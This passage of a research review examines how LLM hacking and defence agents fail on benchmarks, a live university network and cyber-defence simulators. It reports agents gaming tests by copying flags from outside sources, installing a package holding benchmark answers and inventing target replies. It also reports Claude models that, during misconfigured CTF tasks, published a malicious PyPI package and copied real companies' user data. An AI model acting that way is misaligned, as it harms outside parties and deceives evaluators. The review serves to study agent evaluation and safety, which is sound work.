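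This is good evidence that agents often fail to apply what they know. However, real testers can usually see which product they are testing, so the anonymous scores may understate what agents would achieve on well-known software. The scores are a better guide to software that a company wrote for itself, whose name agents would not recognise. A name can also mislead agents, as when Kimi K2.6 recognised one program and looked for old, unrelated flaws in it.

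### What changed with newer models

In the audit by Yu and colleagues, valid successes doubled from 23 with GPT-4.1 to 46 with GPT-5.1. All the improvement came from PentestGPT and PentestAgent, while EnIGMA went from 13 to 12. The number of runs in which an agent tied the weakness to the wrong place fell by 28%, but the number of runs without a working procedure fell by only 13%. Bouchari and colleagues saw a larger change with their simplest agent, which solved 9 of 30 tasks with GPT-4.1 and 19 with GPT-5.

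Deng and colleagues compared five systems, which solved 27 to 39% of the web tasks with GPT-4o and 40 to 49% with GPT-5. On GOAD, the best result rose only from one machine to two. They concluded that stronger models alone would not remove the planning failures. Claude Mythos Preview later completed AISI's 32-step range with a simple agent loop, which is evidence against this conclusion as a general claim.

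The AnonVul results suggest that working out facts particular to the target may be the problem that remains longest. Opus 4.8 was the most successful model, and 59% of its failures came from not working out the site's rules. If a model uses its tools well and keeps to its plan, its remaining failures will increasingly concern such facts. But this pattern comes from a single model, and GPT-5.4 failed more often by pursuing the wrong thing.

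All these results predate the strongest current models. Yang and colleagues tried to include GPT-6 Astra, but its provider's safeguards blocked all 20 attempts.

### How an experiment could separate the explanations

*PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) came closest to a suitable design. It divided a penetration test into stages and gave the model the experts' correct result from the previous stage, so that early mistakes could not affect later stages. The nine models tested, all now old, still did poorly. On average, 69% of the exploits they wrote had correct syntax, but only 26% had the intended effect. The models were given technical details of each weakness, so a lack of general knowledge explains less of this gap than it would in an ordinary test.

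The models were also bad at choosing what to attack next. Their rankings scored an average of 0.25 for agreement with the experts, where 1 means full agreement. Ranking by a standard severity rating, which ignores the particular target, scored 0.245. The models did almost no better on average, even though they had a description of the target and its latest replies.

Supplying correct results from an earlier stage still mixes different kinds of help, because those results contain both technical knowledge and facts about the target. A clearer experiment would vary three kinds of help separately, using the same models and targets:

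1. general instructions for the attack;
2. correct facts about the target, such as which page is vulnerable and whether a login worked;
3. the next goal in a workable plan.

The instructions should help most if agents mainly lack knowledge, the facts if the problem is grounding, and the goals if it is planning. Researchers would have to test all eight combinations of the three, because one kind of help may be useful only together with another. On GOAD, for example, better tools made no difference by themselves.

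About 160 runs would be enough for the experiment, with 20 for each combination of the three kinds of help. Every run counts in all three comparisons, so each compares 80 runs with a given kind of help to 80 without it. That gives about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 20% to 40% at the 5% significance level. Detecting how the kinds of help interact would take more runs, as would allowing for similarities between runs on the same target.

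Two additions would connect the results to the three views. Researchers could present the same facts both as raw tool output and as a short structured record, which would show how much the interface matters. They could also repeat the experiment with each new generation of models. If stronger models close the gap, supplying the facts should help less, because the agents will find them without help. If the benefit persists only for facts that no harmless test can reveal, such as a site's unwritten rules, that would support the view that learned models are a poor fit for open networks.

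Each existing experiment has tested only part of this design. *Rouxii* supplied an explanation of honeypot signs, AnonVul restored the names of programs, and Deng and colleagues added documentation, but they all used different models and tasks. To run the full design on the strongest current models, researchers would need versions without the usual safeguards, as AISI had for Zero Energy.

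## Do results in test networks predict results in live ones?

Almost all the evidence so far on how agents fail comes from targets that researchers built or chose for a test. The main exception is the university study by Lin and colleagues, in which agents and professionals looked for weaknesses in the same live network. The agents included Incalmo, which had done very well in emulated networks, and the researchers also ran one of their agents on puzzles. These comparisons offer a rough check on whether test results carry over to live networks.

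### The study in the university network

The network had 12 subnets with about 8,000 machines. Seven subnets were open to the public, and testers reached the other five through a private connection. Most machines ran Unix-based systems, but the network also had embedded systems, internet-connected devices and a few Windows computers. The university scanned for known weaknesses every month and required intrusion detection on its more sensitive systems. Each tester started with a student-level account and a Kali Linux machine.

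The researchers paid ten professionals $2,000 each and asked them to work for at least ten hours. ARTEMIS has a supervisor that plans the work, sub-agents that do it, and a triage module that tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. One version used GPT-5 throughout, while the other switched between several supervisor models and used Claude Sonnet 4 for its sub-agents. Both ran for 16 hours, but only findings from the first ten hours counted. The other systems were Codex, Claude Code, MAPTA, Incalmo and a simpler scaffold called CyAgent, which ran once with GPT-5 and once with Sonnet 4.

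The rules prohibited destructive actions, and the agents' instructions listed the permitted addresses. The researcher watching an agent could kill its process, shut down its machine or cut its connection. Lin and colleagues saw no tester, human or agent, leave the agreed scope or do anything unsafe.

Each valid finding earned points for how hard it was to detect (*DC*), how hard it was to exploit (*EC*) and how serious it was (*W*):

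- *DC* + *EC* + *W* if the tester exploited the weakness;
- *DC* − 0.2 × *EC* + *W* if the tester only confirmed it.

*DC* and *EC* range from 1 to 10, and *W* is 1, 2, 3, 5 or 8. A default password on a server's management page, for example, earned 3 + 3 + 8 = 14 points. ARTEMIS also reported a critical weakness in the department's name servers, which translate names into network addresses. It confirmed this weakness but did not exploit it, so it earned 2 − 0.2 × 8 + 8 = 8.4 points instead of 18.

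| Place | Tester | Findings submitted | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| 3 | Second-best professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| 14 | CyAgent, Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |
| – | Claude Code, MAPTA, Incalmo | 0 | – | – |

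The better version of ARTEMIS cost $59 an hour, about the same as the $60 that Lin and colleagues give for a professional. The GPT-5 version cost $18 an hour but came seventh.

The score is a poor measure of semantic mismatch because it didn't penalize false reports. The two versions of ARTEMIS together submitted 22 findings, of which the researchers rejected six as invalid and one as a duplicate. The ten professionals submitted 71, of which one was invalid and one was a duplicate. If the scoring had deducted three points for each invalid finding, as many as it awarded for a medium-severity weakness, the higher-scoring version of ARTEMIS would have dropped to third place.

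One rejected finding was that a device accepted default passwords, which may be the "200 OK" case. Three others were that a web application or its internal status pages were open to the public. The researchers' list gives no reasons for rejecting them, but public access is a weakness only if the owner did not intend it, and the pages may not show whether the owner did.

### Two results that did not carry over

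Cybench is a set of 40 CTF tasks that AI developers have often used to measure their models' hacking skills. With GPT-5, ARTEMIS solved 48.6% of the tasks and CyAgent solved 45.9%. These percentages fit 18 and 17 tasks out of 37, so the difference is one task, which Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. In the live network, with the same model, ARTEMIS scored 53.2 and CyAgent scored 19.4, which put CyAgent last.

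Semantic mismatch probably explains little of this gap, since a larger share of CyAgent's findings were valid. CyAgent also stopped after just under two hours. *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals* (Jones, 2025) reports that Codex stopped after 17 minutes. Lin and colleagues say that ARTEMIS adds no security knowledge to its models but helps them plan and carry out long, complicated work. A puzzle on a single machine hardly tests a model's ability to do such work.

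On Cybench, CyAgent solved more tasks with GPT-5 than with Sonnet 4 (45.9% against 35%), but in the live network it scored slightly higher with Sonnet 4. ARTEMIS also did much better there when its sub-agents used Sonnet 4, though its mixture of supervisors may explain part of the difference. Each combination had only one live run, so small differences are weak evidence.

Incalmo's failure at the university is more surprising because it had reached at least one target in 37 of 40 emulated networks. At the university, it stalled during early reconnaissance and found nothing. Lin and colleagues attribute this to its rigid task graph, which determines which tasks can follow which. This fits the concern that an interface can impose its designers' closed-world assumption on a network they did not foresee. The emulated networks had at most 50 machines and a guaranteed route to every target, whereas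 the university had thousands of machines and no such guarantee.

The comparison was not entirely fair to Incalmo. It is designed to reach data and copy it out, while the university study rewarded finding as many weaknesses as possible. Incalmo also accepts only a list of targets, so it did not receive the full instructions that most of the other agents got. With only one failed run, we can't tell whether a small fix would have got it past reconnaissance. Claude Code and MAPTA also found nothing, but only because they refused the task, so their results don't show how well they interpret networks.

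### What ARTEMIS missed and what the people missed

Lin and colleagues chose four weaknesses that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed, then had the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS look for each one again at five levels of help, with up to two hours per attempt. In the paper's table, ARTEMIS found the weakness in 7 of 12 attempts with a high, medium or low level of hints, and in 1 of 8 with only general information or the name of the machine. The paper's text differs from the table for one weakness, and based on the text the figures would be 8 of 12 and 0 of 8.

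ARTEMIS found each of the four weaknesses at least once, so it was able to confirm them all. Lin and colleagues conclude that it had more trouble recognising a weakness than exploiting one, which agrees with what Bouchari and colleagues found on web puzzles. But a hint also shortens the search, and some attempts failed because time ran out. The experiment therefore can't fully separate failures to recognise a sign from failures to reach it in time.

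One of the four weaknesses was in TinyPilot, a device for controlling another computer through a web page. Anyone who opened the page could operate a Windows machine without a password, and 80% of the professionals noticed this. ARTEMIS, which had no graphical browser, looked up known flaws in TinyPilot's software and reported two minor faults in the page's settings. Both faults were real, but ARTEMIS missed that the page gave control of a computer, which is obvious to anyone who sees the computer's desktop on the screen.

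Mismatch could also favor ARTEMIS. Several of the university's servers had iDRAC, a Dell system for managing a server remotely. Six of the ten professionals found a weakness in one with a modern web interface. Another was the old server that browsers refused to load because of its outdated encryption. Both versions of ARTEMIS got into it with a command-line program that can skip the browser's security check.

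The browser's refusal usually means that a site is unsafe or unreachable, but here it reflected only the browser's own rules, and the server was still answering. Lin and colleagues say that no human found this weakness, though their list of findings credits one professional with finding default passwords on the same old version of iDRAC, perhaps on another machine. The case suggests that the familiar meaning of a sign can mislead people too. It also suggests that a live network isn't simply a harder version of a test network for an agent, because it also contains old equipment that is awkward for people but easy for a program that works with text.

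### Why a test can flatter an agent

The builders of a puzzle make sure that it has a solution, which changes what an odd detail is worth as evidence. Suppose that an agent's checks confirm 90% of real weaknesses but also, wrongly, 5% of harmless oddities (invented figures). If one oddity in five is a real weakness, as might be true of a puzzle, then

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 82%

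of its confirmed findings are correct. If only one in fifty is real, as might be true of a large live network, the figure drops to

(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 27%.

Although the agent is equally good at checking on test and live networks, a test with few harmless oddities gives little warning of how many false reports the agent will produce on a live network.

Capturing a flag also doesn't prove that the agent exploited the target to get it. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,435 attempts by six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, at 240 puzzles from four collections. It counted a solution as demonstrated only if the first step that exploited the target came before the first appearance of the flag. The share of flags that met this test ranged from 62% in Cybench to 87% in the highest-scoring collection.

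Not all of the other flags came from cheating. In 127 cases the flag first appeared in the model's reasoning, and human reviewers judged that the model had worked it out there in 115 of them. That may be a valid way to solve some puzzles, such as breaking a code. Still, when Milner and colleagues counted only demonstrated exploits, every model's score fell by 17 to 23% and the ranking of the models changed. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.60, where 1 would mean no change. A developer choosing between two models by their flag counts could therefore pick the one that exploits targets less often.

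Tests usually leave out the people around a network as well. In his talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) said that AISI moved from public puzzles to its own ranges because the puzzles lacked realism, had limited complexity and represented defensive monitoring poorly. AISI's ranges have also mostly lacked users and defenders, so an agent loses no points for an action that would disrupt somebody's work in a live network.

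### When the answers are already in the training data

A model may also have seen a test's answers during training, which researchers call data leakage. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. Two reviewers checked each paper for nine common faults, and every paper had at least one. Data leakage affected, or probably affected, 47 papers (65%).

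In 27 of the 47 papers, the reviewers marked leakage as likely without explicit evidence, for instance because the test data had been public before the model's training ended. Most of the papers covered subjects other than testing agents in networks, such as finding flaws in source code and resisting attacks on language models.

Evertz and colleagues measured the effect of leakage by training a small model to find vulnerable code and deliberately including part of the test set in its training data. Adding a fifth of the test set raised F1 by 0.08 to 0.11, and adding more raised it almost in proportion. To look for leakage in seven general-purpose models, they gave each one the first halves of 100 descriptions of code changes and 100 functions from PrimeVul, a public collection of vulnerable code, and asked for the rest. No model reproduced any of them, so the public availability of a test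 set doesn't prove that a model has memorised the answers.

*CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) provides the most direct comparison for CTF tasks. Agents using three older models solved 6.3% of the puzzles in five live competitions, where nobody had published solutions yet, compared with 14.4% of an established collection from 2017 to 2023. The new puzzles may have been harder, though. Lee and colleagues also told two of the models to ignore anything they already knew about the old puzzles, and successes fell from 49 to 35 out of 360 attempts. If the attempts were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten, and the instruction may also have discouraged the models from using other useful knowledge.

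Looking up answers during a test is easier to prove. When Lee and colleagues gave an agent web search, its success rate rose from 12.6% to 24.1%, and the logs contained 71 attempts to cheat. In 63 of these, the agent copied the flag from an outside source. In one case it installed a software package that contained all the benchmark's answers. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found only four such cases on Cybench, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. How often this happens evidently depends on the test and on what the agent can access.

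Memorised flags also seem to be rare, since Milner and colleagues traced only nine to training or earlier exposure. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) describes models that invented an entire exchange, including the target's replies, and then gave a memorised flag without contacting the target. On a live network, where there is no flag to remember, the same behaviour would produce a report based on invented replies.

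Learning from published solutions is a less obvious problem because it involves no cheating. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes a model that gained 13.1 percentage points on three sets of CTF tasks after extra training on players' accounts of how they solved puzzles. A model learns real techniques from such accounts, but it also learns how puzzles work, including the expectation that every oddity is a clue. We can't tell from a higher puzzle score how much of each it has learned.

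### Tests that underrate agents

Jones, who helped lead the university study, draws nearly the opposite lesson, arguing that existing tests make agents look less dangerous than they are because they use scaffolds that stop early. His employer, Gray Swan, sells security evaluations and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the scores of ARTEMIS and CyAgent with the same model support it. AISI found that limits on computing have a similar effect. In its work with Irregular, recent models made productive use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger. AISI still limits the tasks used for its time estimates to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable, and acknowledges that this understates what the models can do.

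An agent's test score can lead people to overestimate how well it reads a live network and underestimate how much damage it could do there. For example, the Cybench score of ARTEMIS with GPT-5 did not indicate that almost half the agent's findings would be invalid or duplicates, or that it would outscore five of the ten professionals.

### A study that would settle the question

The university study is too small to show how well test results predict live ones. Only three combinations of scaffold and model had both a Cybench score and a live score, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their samples were too small for reliable statistical tests. The professionals also had only ten hours of active work, spread over up to four days, whereas most penetration tests last one or two weeks.

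The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked, so the agents had less need to work out whether an attack had failed because of their own mistake or because someone had stopped it. The models are also out of date. GPT-5 solved less than half of Cybench in this study, but Anthropic's strongest models have since solved every task in the company's own tests. Zero Energy suggests that newer models would do better in a live network too, but it had no users and only one goal.

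A better study would test about 20 combinations of model and scaffold, along with professionals, in three places: a range with planted weaknesses, a private copy of a live network, and the live network itself. With 20 combinations, researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.6 between test scores and live scores. Lin and colleagues plan to build such copies.

The copy of the live network would help explain any difference. If agents make more false reports in the copy than on the range, the likely causes are old equipment, odd settings and the lack of planted weaknesses. If they make more in the live network than in the copy, the likely causes are users, defenders and changes during the test.

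Each run in the copy should start from the same conditions. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* does this with real phones, databases and other systems. Most of its challenges have no known solution, but every model starts from the same configuration and has the same goal. A hidden flag still proves success, so the score doesn't measure how many false reports an agent would send to a client.

Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *From Controlled to the Wild*, propose scoring the reports themselves. Researchers first list the target's known weaknesses, and a language model matches each report to the list. Each weakness counts only once. Experts then review the reports that match nothing and add any real weakness they confirm, because the list for a realistic target may be incomplete and a correct report could otherwise count as a mistake. Conde and colleagues, most of whom work at the security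 firm Ethiack, also recommend running each agent several times and scoring the runs both separately and together, since different runs may find different weaknesses.

The live part would be the hardest to arrange. The security staff would have to defend the network as usual without knowing when the agents would attack, while a separate group would be able to stop the agents. The staff would also want to fix serious weaknesses as soon as they learned of them, so later agents would face a safer network than earlier ones. Testing the agents in random order would keep this from systematically favouring one model. Because live runs can disturb users, most of the repeated runs would have to take place in the copy. If results there predicted the live ones well, developers could test later models on such copies instead of on the live network.

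## Do defending agents cope when the network or its description changes?

A live network differs from a test network in many ways, so it is hard to tell which difference made an agent fail. In a simulator, researchers can change one thing, such as the number of machines or the format of the logs, and keep the attack the same. Defence suits such tests because researchers already train defenders in simulators, mostly with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions improve a numerical score. Researchers can also compare language models with these trained defenders.

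### The CAGE 4 scenario

CybORG (Cyber Operations Research Gym) is the simulator used in TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4*, a public contest held in 2024. TTCP is a defence research partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues report in *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* that the organisers designed the scenario to test teams of trained defenders on an enterprise network.

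The network belongs to a military base that controls drones. Four defenders protect one security zone each, and a fifth protects the three zones of the headquarters. The attacker always keeps a foothold in a contractor's network that nobody defends. Each zone has one to six servers and three to ten user machines, and the numbers vary between episodes, so a defender cannot memorise one layout.

A defender sees alerts from its own part of the network, the firewall settings and the connections that current policy allows. Most defenders can also exchange 8-bit messages. Some alerts are false, because each action by an ordinary user has a 1% chance of looking malicious. The defender can then:

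- analyse a machine (two time steps);
- set up a decoy service (two steps);
- remove malicious processes (three steps);
- restore a machine to a known good state (five steps);
- block or allow traffic between zones (one step).

The team starts at zero and loses points when users cannot work or the attacker disrupts a service. The official score is the average over 100 episodes of 500 steps each.

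The penalty for the same action changes during an episode. At first, the defender loses one point for each failed piece of work in Operational Zone A, but it loses ten while that zone's mission is active. If a machine's user there tries to work at every step, restoring the machine can therefore lose the defender 5 points early on and 50 during the mission. Policy also changes, so the contractor's network is allowed to connect to Restricted Zone A at first but not during the mission. The simulator announces these changes, whereas on a live network a defender might have to find out about them.

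### Training for the wrong game

Oesch, Austria and colleagues (2024) conclude in *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* that a defender trained with the wrong detection rates may fail on a real network. In the version of CybORG for the second CAGE contest, the defender by default saw everything the attacker did. They replaced this with detection rates they considered realistic, such as 50% when the attacker added a user and 5% when it opened a session, and this changed how well the defender performed.

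In the terms of the formula for beliefs, such a defender has learned the wrong *O*. Suppose that an attacker has opened a session on one machine in ten (an invented figure). If the defender sees every session, a machine without an alert is safe. If it sees only 5% of them, the chance that a silent machine has an intruder is

(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 9.5%,

which is almost as high as before. A defender that learned to leave silent machines alone would leave nearly all the intruders in place.

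Neural networks usually need a fixed number of inputs and possible actions, so adding a machine or a new countermeasure can require retraining the defender. Better detection rates would not remove this limitation. Oesch and colleagues show in simulation that detection rates matter, but they did not test a trained defender on a real network.

Retraining has since become less of a problem. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) describes a trained defender that protects CAGE 4 network segments of different sizes and layouts without retraining. Language models may still have an advantage on unfamiliar networks. *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (2026) reports that a language-model attacker won 95% of the time on a new layout, compared with 65.5% for the best trained approach.

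### Language models as defenders in CAGE 4

CybORG describes the network to a defender in lists of numbers. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* used a program to turn these into a short text report for a language model. The report gave the defender's name, the mission phase, the last action and its result, the other defenders' messages, and any suspicious activity. The model replied with an action and a reason. At each step it received only its standing instructions and the current report, so it had little record of earlier events. The instructions did not mention that this was a game or explain the scoring.

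A team of five GPT-4o-mini agents averaged −2,547 points against several types of attacker. Five trained defenders based on KEEP, one of the best entries in the contest, averaged −493. Against an attacker that concentrated on disrupting services, the language models did worse than no defence at all. The researchers ran only two episodes per set-up, but luck is unlikely to explain a gap of over 2,000 points. The gap is weak evidence of how well the models understood the network, because the KEEP defenders were trained using the score and the language models did not know what it rewarded. GPT-4o-mini was also a small model and is now several generations old.

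The model's misreadings are more informative. When the instructions did not define the action "Remove", the model assumed that it disconnected a machine, but in CAGE 4 it deletes malicious processes. Adding a definition corrected this. Definitions may also have had an unwanted effect. The instructions warned that restoring machines and blocking traffic could disrupt users, and the researchers suspect that this warning made the models avoid both.

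The researchers also examined 499 decisions by o3-mini, which worked alongside four trained defenders. It sometimes attributed one defender's message to a different defender. In a group of 93 decisions, it responded to failed actions, many of them attempts to set up decoys, by looking for a configuration fault or an attacker. But a decoy in CAGE 4 also fails when a legitimate service is already running on the machine. The study does not give the cause of the failures, but if some happened this way, o3-mini was investigating a harmless rule of the simulator as a possible attack, which would be a case of semantic mismatch.

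### When the simulator ignores an order

The CAGE 4 score can also mislead people. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, found that the simulator discards any order to a defender that is still busy with an earlier one. It gives no error message, the documented observation does not show whether a defender is busy, and the official record shows only that the defender did nothing. The simulator also deducts one point for every order to restore a machine, even if it discards the order, and the contest's scoring tables omit this penalty.

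KEEP avoids the problem by checking whether it is busy. When Rice and colleagues switched off this check, KEEP lost another 99.6 points per episode, on top of its normal loss of about 191.

Rice and colleagues initially made this mistake themselves by treating an order as if it were an action. They wrote a program that supervised trained defenders by ordering them to restore compromised machines. Against a particularly damaging attacker, the orders closed 54% of the gap between KEEP and a defender with perfect information, but only 17% of the gap for H-MARL, another leading defender. They concluded that H-MARL was harder to direct, but the simulator had carried out only 36% of the orders to H-MARL, compared with 61% of those to KEEP. When the program waited until a defender was free before giving an order, it closed 74% of the gap for KEEP and 73% for H-MARL, so the earlier difference came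 from a rule of the simulator rather than H-MARL's design.

The hidden penalty probably explains little of the language models' poor result. They had no option to wait while busy, so they must have issued orders that the simulator discarded, but only orders to restore a machine incurred a one-point penalty. The o3-mini agent avoided restore orders, although the study doesn't report how many the GPT-4o-mini team issued.

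### Planning and execution on larger networks

Newer results look much better for language models. *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah, 2026) divided the defence between a planner and an executor. Every five steps, the planner chose which part of the network to protect. At each step, the executor could set up a decoy, isolate a machine or do nothing. The tests used a different simulator, Cyberwheel, with networks of 15, 100 and 1,010 machines.

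A trained policy or a language model could play either role. The researchers trained the policies separately for each network size but used the language models unchanged. In each cell below, the first figure is the percentage of steps in which the attacker spread to a new machine, and the second is the percentage in which it disrupted its target.

| Planner and executor | 15 machines | 100 machines | 1,010 machines |
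|---|---|---|---|
| Both trained | 5.32 / 1.22 | 14.88 / 5.10 | 17.95 / 15.20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B plans, trained executor | 7.15 / 16.45 | 11.95 / 3.20 | 11.75 / 9.25 |
| Llama-3.3-70B in both roles | 1.15 / 0.10 | 1.40 / 0.05 | 1.00 / 0.00 |
| Trendyol-70B, specialised in security, in both roles | 1.30 / 0.05 | 8.70 / 2.80 | 14.45 / 11.60 |
| Llama-3.2-3B in both roles | 10.60 / 4.45 | 17.85 / 5.75 | 17.00 / 14.10 |

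Llama-3.3-70B contained the attacker almost completely on every network size when it controlled both roles. Trendyol-70B is just as large and has specialist training, but it did badly on the biggest network. So neither model size nor knowledge of security was enough by itself.

Doppalapudi and colleagues conclude that good execution matters more than adding a language model as planner, but the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. On the largest network, the trained executor produced exactly the same results with each of three language models as planner. Either the models all chose much the same parts of the network, or their choices had little effect on the executor. The researchers also did not test a trained planner with a language model as executor.

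The tests changed the size of the network much more than the meaning of its signals. Every model received the same kinds of information, including the simulator's estimate of how far the attack had progressed, which left the models less to interpret. The attacker also followed the same script throughout. All the results come from one random seed, with 20 episodes per set-up.

The measures in the table also do not count harm to users. A defender that isolated many healthy machines could stop the attacker and still be useless to the organisation. The simulator penalised unnecessary isolation, but the published results do not include those penalties. CAGE 4 mainly measures whether people can keep working, so the difference between the poor scores there and the good ones here does not necessarily mean that newer models interpret networks better.

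In *Ask the Expert*, Martinez, Satyam and colleagues (2026) use a language model only during training, because they consider it too slow and risky to control a live defence. The model suggests how to treat compromised machines, and the agent gets a bonus for following the advice. The bonus is at most 0.01 points per step, so one bad suggestion can do little damage. In the first two CAGE scenarios, this produced better average final scores than ordinary training. However, the trained agent has no access to the language model, so it cannot use the model's general knowledge when the network changes.

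### The same defence under another name

Malacaria and Zhang (2026), in *Structured but Fragile*, changed how they described a defence while leaving the defence itself alone. They used seven attack graphs, based on real threats such as ransomware and the theft of payment cards. An attack graph shows the steps an attacker can take towards a target. The defender has a limited budget for security controls, each of which makes certain steps less likely to succeed. If *p*<sub>e</sub>(*s*) is the chance that the attacker completes step *e* against a set of controls *s*, the risk is

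*R*(*s*) = max over all paths of the product of *p*<sub>e</sub>(*s*) along the path.

The attacker sees the defence and takes the best remaining path, so the optimal defence is the affordable set of controls with the lowest *R*. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits first and the other responds.

To see why the graph matters, suppose two paths lead to a database and the defender can buy two controls. Two controls are available on the first path, each of which cuts the attacker's chance to a tenth. The only control on the second path cuts it to 0.4. Buying both controls for the first path leaves the second open, so *R* = 1. Buying one for each path gives *R* = 0.4.

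Language models chose defences close to the optimum on the smaller graphs but further from it on the larger ones. This part of the study mainly measures skill. The optimum also depends on assumed numbers for each control, while the models received only ratings such as "high" and "medium".

Malacaria and Zhang then asked four models, including ChatGPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to grade finished defences from 1 (very bad) to 6 (excellent). One defence was deliberately poor. In some tests they labelled it "optimal defender" and left the truly optimal one unnamed. They also varied the instructions and the form of the grades.

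| Instructions and form of grade | Poor defence, no label | Poor defence, labelled "optimal" | Optimal defence, no label | Cases where the labelled poor defence scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the reduction in risk; grade in words | 1.76 | 3.44 | 4.82 | 26% |
| Judge controls, cost and coverage; grade in words | 2.17 | 4.40 | 4.59 | 43% |
| Judge controls, cost and coverage; grade in numbers | 3.32 | 5.30 | 4.74 | 71% |

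The label alone raised the poor defence's grade by 1.7 to 2.2 points. With numerical grades, the poor defence scored higher than the optimal one on average. Calling the optimal defence "poor" lowered its grade by 0.44 points under the first set of instructions.

These changes distinguish a mistake about meaning from a lack of skill. A model that cannot follow attack paths may grade the poor defence too highly, but the graph and the controls are equally difficult under either name, so the change in grade must come from the label or from random variation between runs. Variation is unlikely to explain so large a shift. When Malacaria and Zhang swapped the names of the models that had produced the defences, evaluators' average grades for work carrying their own name did not change. Skill could still matter indirectly, because a model that is unsure of its analysis may rely more on a label.

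The experiment is also the reverse of the login case at the university, where ARTEMIS saw a familiar sign whose meaning had changed. Here, the models saw a new label on something that had not changed. A reliable defender has to respond to changes in meaning and ignore changes that affect only the label. An attacker on a live network can give a malicious program a harmless name, so relying on labels could be risky. But the study tested grades for ready-made defences, not whether a label would change the actions of an agent that could investigate.

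The models did not depend on every familiar word. Replacing the names of the controls with numbers barely changed the grades they gave, as long as they still had the graph. Without the graph, the grade for the simple strategy of buying the most effective controls rose from 3.77 to 5.42, above the grade for the optimal defence. That rise reflects missing information, because no evaluator could tell which paths remained open.

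The models did favour general knowledge over the graph in one case. When they graded a retailer's defences with numbers, they preferred one that encrypted card data throughout the payment process. This is well known and effective for shops, but it covered the attack paths in this graph less well than the optimal defence. The preference disappeared when the models graded in words.

### The same attack in another log format

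*ARENA* (Barbieri, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general method for testing whether a defender's ability carries over to another environment. It describes each test by five parts: the attacker's intent, the environment, the observations it produces, the defender and the rules the defender must obey. The method keeps the intent and the rules fixed, changes the environment or its observations, and compares the same defender's results before and after the change.

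ARENA reports separate results for detection, grounding (connecting an attack to the right process or machine), cost and compliance with the rules. An agent can fail by submitting a report with the wrong structure, naming something that its evidence does not support, exceeding its query budget, or proposing a forbidden action. ARENA checks for these failures with fixed rules, so the agent does not grade itself.

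So far, the method has results only from a small experiment. Barbieri and colleagues wrote a record of 11 events: five stages of a ransomware attack, three unrelated events and three legitimate actions that resembled attacks. They converted it into the formats of three monitoring tools, Elastic, Splunk and osquery. The Elastic and Splunk versions use different names for the facts, but both keep the facts about each event together. The osquery version puts a process and its network connection in separate rows that share an identification number.

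A simple rule-based defender detected all five attack stages in every format. It also linked all five to the right process or machine in Elastic and Splunk, but only three in osquery. A second version that joined the separate osquery rows linked all five correctly, so the data had contained the necessary information and the first defender had failed to combine it. Both defenders would have scored perfectly on a test that measured only detection.

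Barbieri and colleagues also ran Claude Opus 4.8 once. It detected and correctly linked all five stages in Elastic and Splunk but only one in osquery. Osquery also produced more rows, and Opus exceeded the reading budget, so the run cannot show whether the split records or their number caused the drop. Still, different field names caused no visible problems, much as the grades in *Structured but Fragile* held up when the controls' names were removed. A better interface could join the rows before the model sees them, if its designers know which rows belong together.

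None of these runs involved a live network or an attacker who responded to the defence. Barbieri and colleagues have also specified, but not run, a test on a mobile phone network, where the defender would see radio performance measurements instead of ordinary computer logs.

The experiment also kept the site's rules fixed, so it cannot show whether an agent notices that one site forbids what another allows. ARENA could test this by changing only the rules, so that the agent sees the same events in the same format but the correct response is different.

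## Do agents recognise that a network is real?

An agent that mistakes a live network for an exercise can harm real people, however well it interprets individual replies. Agents attacked real targets several times during hacking tests run by Anthropic and AISI. Both organisations later replayed parts of the runs with altered information to find out whether the models had failed to recognise that the targets were real or had recognised it and continued anyway.

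### Four incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models got into outsiders' computer systems. All four happened during CTF tasks built by the same partner company. The agent was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. The instructions did not specify which systems it could attack, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off.

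| Model | What it did | How it read the situation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public collection that supplies most Python software | Called the internet a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into machines near its own target after the target had shut down | Decided that it was inside a replica of the whole internet, then recognised a real company and stopped |
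| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Copied user data from a company with nearly the same name as its fictional target | Saw that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the task |
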